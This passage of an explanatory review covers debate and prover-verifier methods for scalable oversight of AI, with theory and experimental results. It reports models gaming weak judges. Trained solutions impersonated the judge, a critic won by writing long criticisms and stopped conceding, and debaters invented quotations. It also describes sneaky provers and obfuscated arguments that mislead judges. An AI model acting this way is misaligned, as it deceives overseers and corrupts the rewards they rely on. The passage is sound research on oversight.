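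In theory, these replies let a limited judge settle very large questions. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can check whether one number is prime, but can't check a billion. So Alice must also split her total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that count the same way, and after about 30 rounds only one number is left for the judge to check.

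Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If the debate is limited to one answer and one attack, the pattern of a draft and a revision, the judge can settle only what most theorists believe is a much smaller class of problems.

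All of this depends on the condition that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which may or may not hold in practice. It held in the one experiment in the original paper. Two agents saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to an image classifier acting as the judge. One agent argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, while the honest agent won 88.9% of the time when the agents chose the six pixels.

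That figure comes from games in which the dishonest agent had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed. When the dishonest agent could change its answer during the game, the honest agent won only 74.4% of the time. Commitment therefore helps the judge, at least in this game. But neither agent could lie about a pixel, which makes the game much easier to judge than an argument in words.

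### Errors that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he knows which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions in a similar format, the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

They illustrate this with a large number that is hard to factor. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims: there is no factor below some value, and there is none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. It can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge has no good way to tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano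 call this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution to it.

A reviser doesn't need to find the mistake, because it can write a new answer that relies on the quick test. But the judge must still decide whether the new answer is better, and if it can't follow either proof, it can only compare two confidently written texts.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by giving Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to pick out the false one. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains in proportion to his error, and he loses the same amount. The debate continues on the claim she chose until it reaches something a person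 can judge.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that her argument as a whole is certainly wrong while giving each separate claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, her average gain is

$$0.9\times(1-0.9)+0.1\times(0-0.9)=0$$

She can't profit from an error that she can't find herself, so hiding one no longer pays.

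However, the protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure an argument's fragility by a number $\rho$. If each of the smaller claims has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing. An argument that needs all ten of its claims has a $\rho$ of 10. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has a $\rho$ of 4, however many studies there are. The protocol sets a limit on $\rho$ in advance, and an honest Alice can be sure of winning only with an argument that stays within it.

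They prove that Alice almost always answers correctly at equilibrium, given such arguments and a prover that can answer every smaller question it raises. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium like the one in SLHF, with Alice as the leader. Bob needs more computation than Alice, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small models with this protocol, but the models learned too little to show whether it prevents obfuscation.

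### Does an opponent help the judge?

The most encouraging early results came from experiments in which the judges lacked information that the debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, each question having two possible answers. The debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't, but a tool checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with a lone adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

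| Judge | No help | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive, mainly by sampling up to 16 and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate when two debaters opposed each other, but less accurate when they heard only one adviser. In a debate, the extra skill helped the side arguing for the truth more than the other side. Choosing among arguments increased persuasiveness more than revising them in response to criticism did.

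In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether these gains depended on the hidden story. Across nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, debate always beat a lone adviser assigned an answer to defend. It clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On those tasks, giving the judge the article worked better than debate. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped a little or not at all.

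Preference judges are usually in this second position, since they see the same prompt as the drafter and the reviser. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this case with newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Compared with hearing only the first model defend its work, debate improved judgement in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. In the other two, the change was close to zero.

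Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests that developers could test whether a reviser recognises good answers better than the judge does before relying on it.

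Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they already wanted to hear. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a lone adviser, accuracy was roughly unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

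Debate therefore did more than make people easier to persuade. But each question had two options, so an accuracy of 57.6% is not far above guessing. Weighted votes among several people reached 65.3% after a debate. Debate had less consistent effects on language-model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

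### Training against a critic

These experiments test debate as an aid to judgement, but the original idea was to train models with it. Training gives both sides thousands of rounds to learn which arguments fool the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain from such training, again on stories that the judge couldn't read.

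The strongest result since then is from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model wrote a solution as Alice, then criticised it as Bob. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts that accepted her answer, and Bob's was the remaining share. The table gives Alice's best accuracy on new problems.

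| Training reward | Alice's best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The 2-point gain closes about 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy peaked and began to fall. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated another participant, such as the judge. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the 2-point gain because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

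Bob also learned to game the judge. With no length limit, he won almost every debate by writing long criticisms. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also kept him from explaining subtle errors properly. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because he was rewarded only when Alice lost. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained this way will game the judge unless something restrains it. Judges can apparently become more accurate on average even as the arguments they read become less honest.

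One of their side experiments bears directly on SLHF. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The model learned to game the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time, because the judge's choices depended on more than correctness. This happened even though a correct solution could expose a wrong one. The test was preliminary, and the model wrote the two solutions independently rather than revising one to produce the other. Still, the result suggests that comparing two finished answers may protect a judge less than a short, pointed criticism does.

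It is less clear that the critic needs training. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated debate training by generating many solutions and criticisms and choosing those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic reversed this, but choosing the most damaging criticisms added almost nothing more. Kenton and colleagues, however, got no benefit from a critic that didn't train alongside Alice. The results may differ because picking the best of 10 or 20 answers puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run, in which Alice could learn to get past a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 problems in its main tests.

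### Who speaks last

Speaking order matters most when the speakers can adapt. In the digit game, moving second raised the honest agent's win rate from 67.4% to 81.5% when the dishonest agent could change its claim, but only from 87.4% to 90.4% when the dishonest agent had to commit to one. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work suggested that judges favour the second speaker.

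In draft-and-revise training, nobody criticises the revision, so the judge has to notice by itself if the reviser invents a brand name. A lone adviser's argument also goes unchallenged, and in that setting more persuasive text made judges less accurate.

A natural remedy is a third turn, in which the drafter reads the revision and may point out one fault. The evidence on such rebuttals is mixed:

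- With a judge that could reason at length, Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from letting Alice reply to Bob. When they weakened the judge by allowing it only a short response and no reasoning, the reply helped a lot, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched what she had reached with the stronger judge and no reply.
- Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, although they didn't train the debaters.
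- Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

A third turn is therefore most worth trying when the judge is weak, as the small reward models in the SLHF experiments were. It wouldn't necessarily make the exchange more honest. With the weakened judge, the verdicts improved, but Bob invented quotations and Alice answered in capital letters.

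### A helpful writer and a sneaky one

All of these methods keep the judge fixed, whereas prover–verifier training also improves it. A weaker model, the verifier, reads solutions from a helpful writer that argues for correct answers and a sneaky writer that argues for wrong ones. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. For the verifier to keep accepting its solutions, the helpful writer has to make them easy enough for a weaker reader to check.

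*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applied this to school mathematics. Elasky and colleagues describe the paper as a way to make reasoning easier to follow. It reports a tension between solving problems well and writing solutions that are easy to judge. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by separating the two jobs. A solver finds an answer, and a second model, the translator, writes a version that the verifier can check. The translator has an equal chance of playing the faithful or the sneaky role. In the sneaky role, it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it.

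The faithful translator is a kind of reviser, but its reward depends on whether the verifier can check the result, not on whether anyone prefers it to the original. A reward like this might suit the factual parts of an ordinary answer. For instance, a reviser could learn to say which part of the Reddit post each detail comes from.

The verifier needs examples with known labels, though, and preference data seldom include them. A sneaky reviser could supply them by planting a specific error in a good answer, much as OpenAI's contractors planted bugs to train CriticGPT. The verifier could learn to catch invented prices this way, but it wouldn't learn whether readers prefer a short summary to a detailed one.

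### Questions without a right answer

Nearly all of this research uses questions with a right answer, and the theory depends on there being one. In the vacation example, two moves are enough only if some destination beats all the others. If preferences form a cycle, Bob can truthfully answer any proposal by naming a destination that most people prefer. Further turns only take the debate round the cycle, since there is no lie to expose, and the second speaker wins because of how the preferences are structured.

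Barnes and Christiano stopped asking whether a claim was true, because "true" was too ambiguous, and instead asked which of two answers was better. That makes debate easier to apply to advice and writing, but debate still assumes the judge can settle the smallest disagreements consistently, and people with different tastes may never agree on those disagreements. Kenton and colleagues also expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or mere plausibility when no objective answer is available.

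Debate can still help with the facts that a preference depends on. The traveller who likes Bali needs to know about the passport, and a reader choosing between two summaries needs to know that one has the wrong price. But a debater can also argue about what the reader should value, for example that a summary should be short. In a mathematics experiment, researchers can count how often an argument moves the judge towards the right answer. If an argument persuades someone to choose the shorter summary, no answer key shows whether they understood their own preference better or simply gave in.
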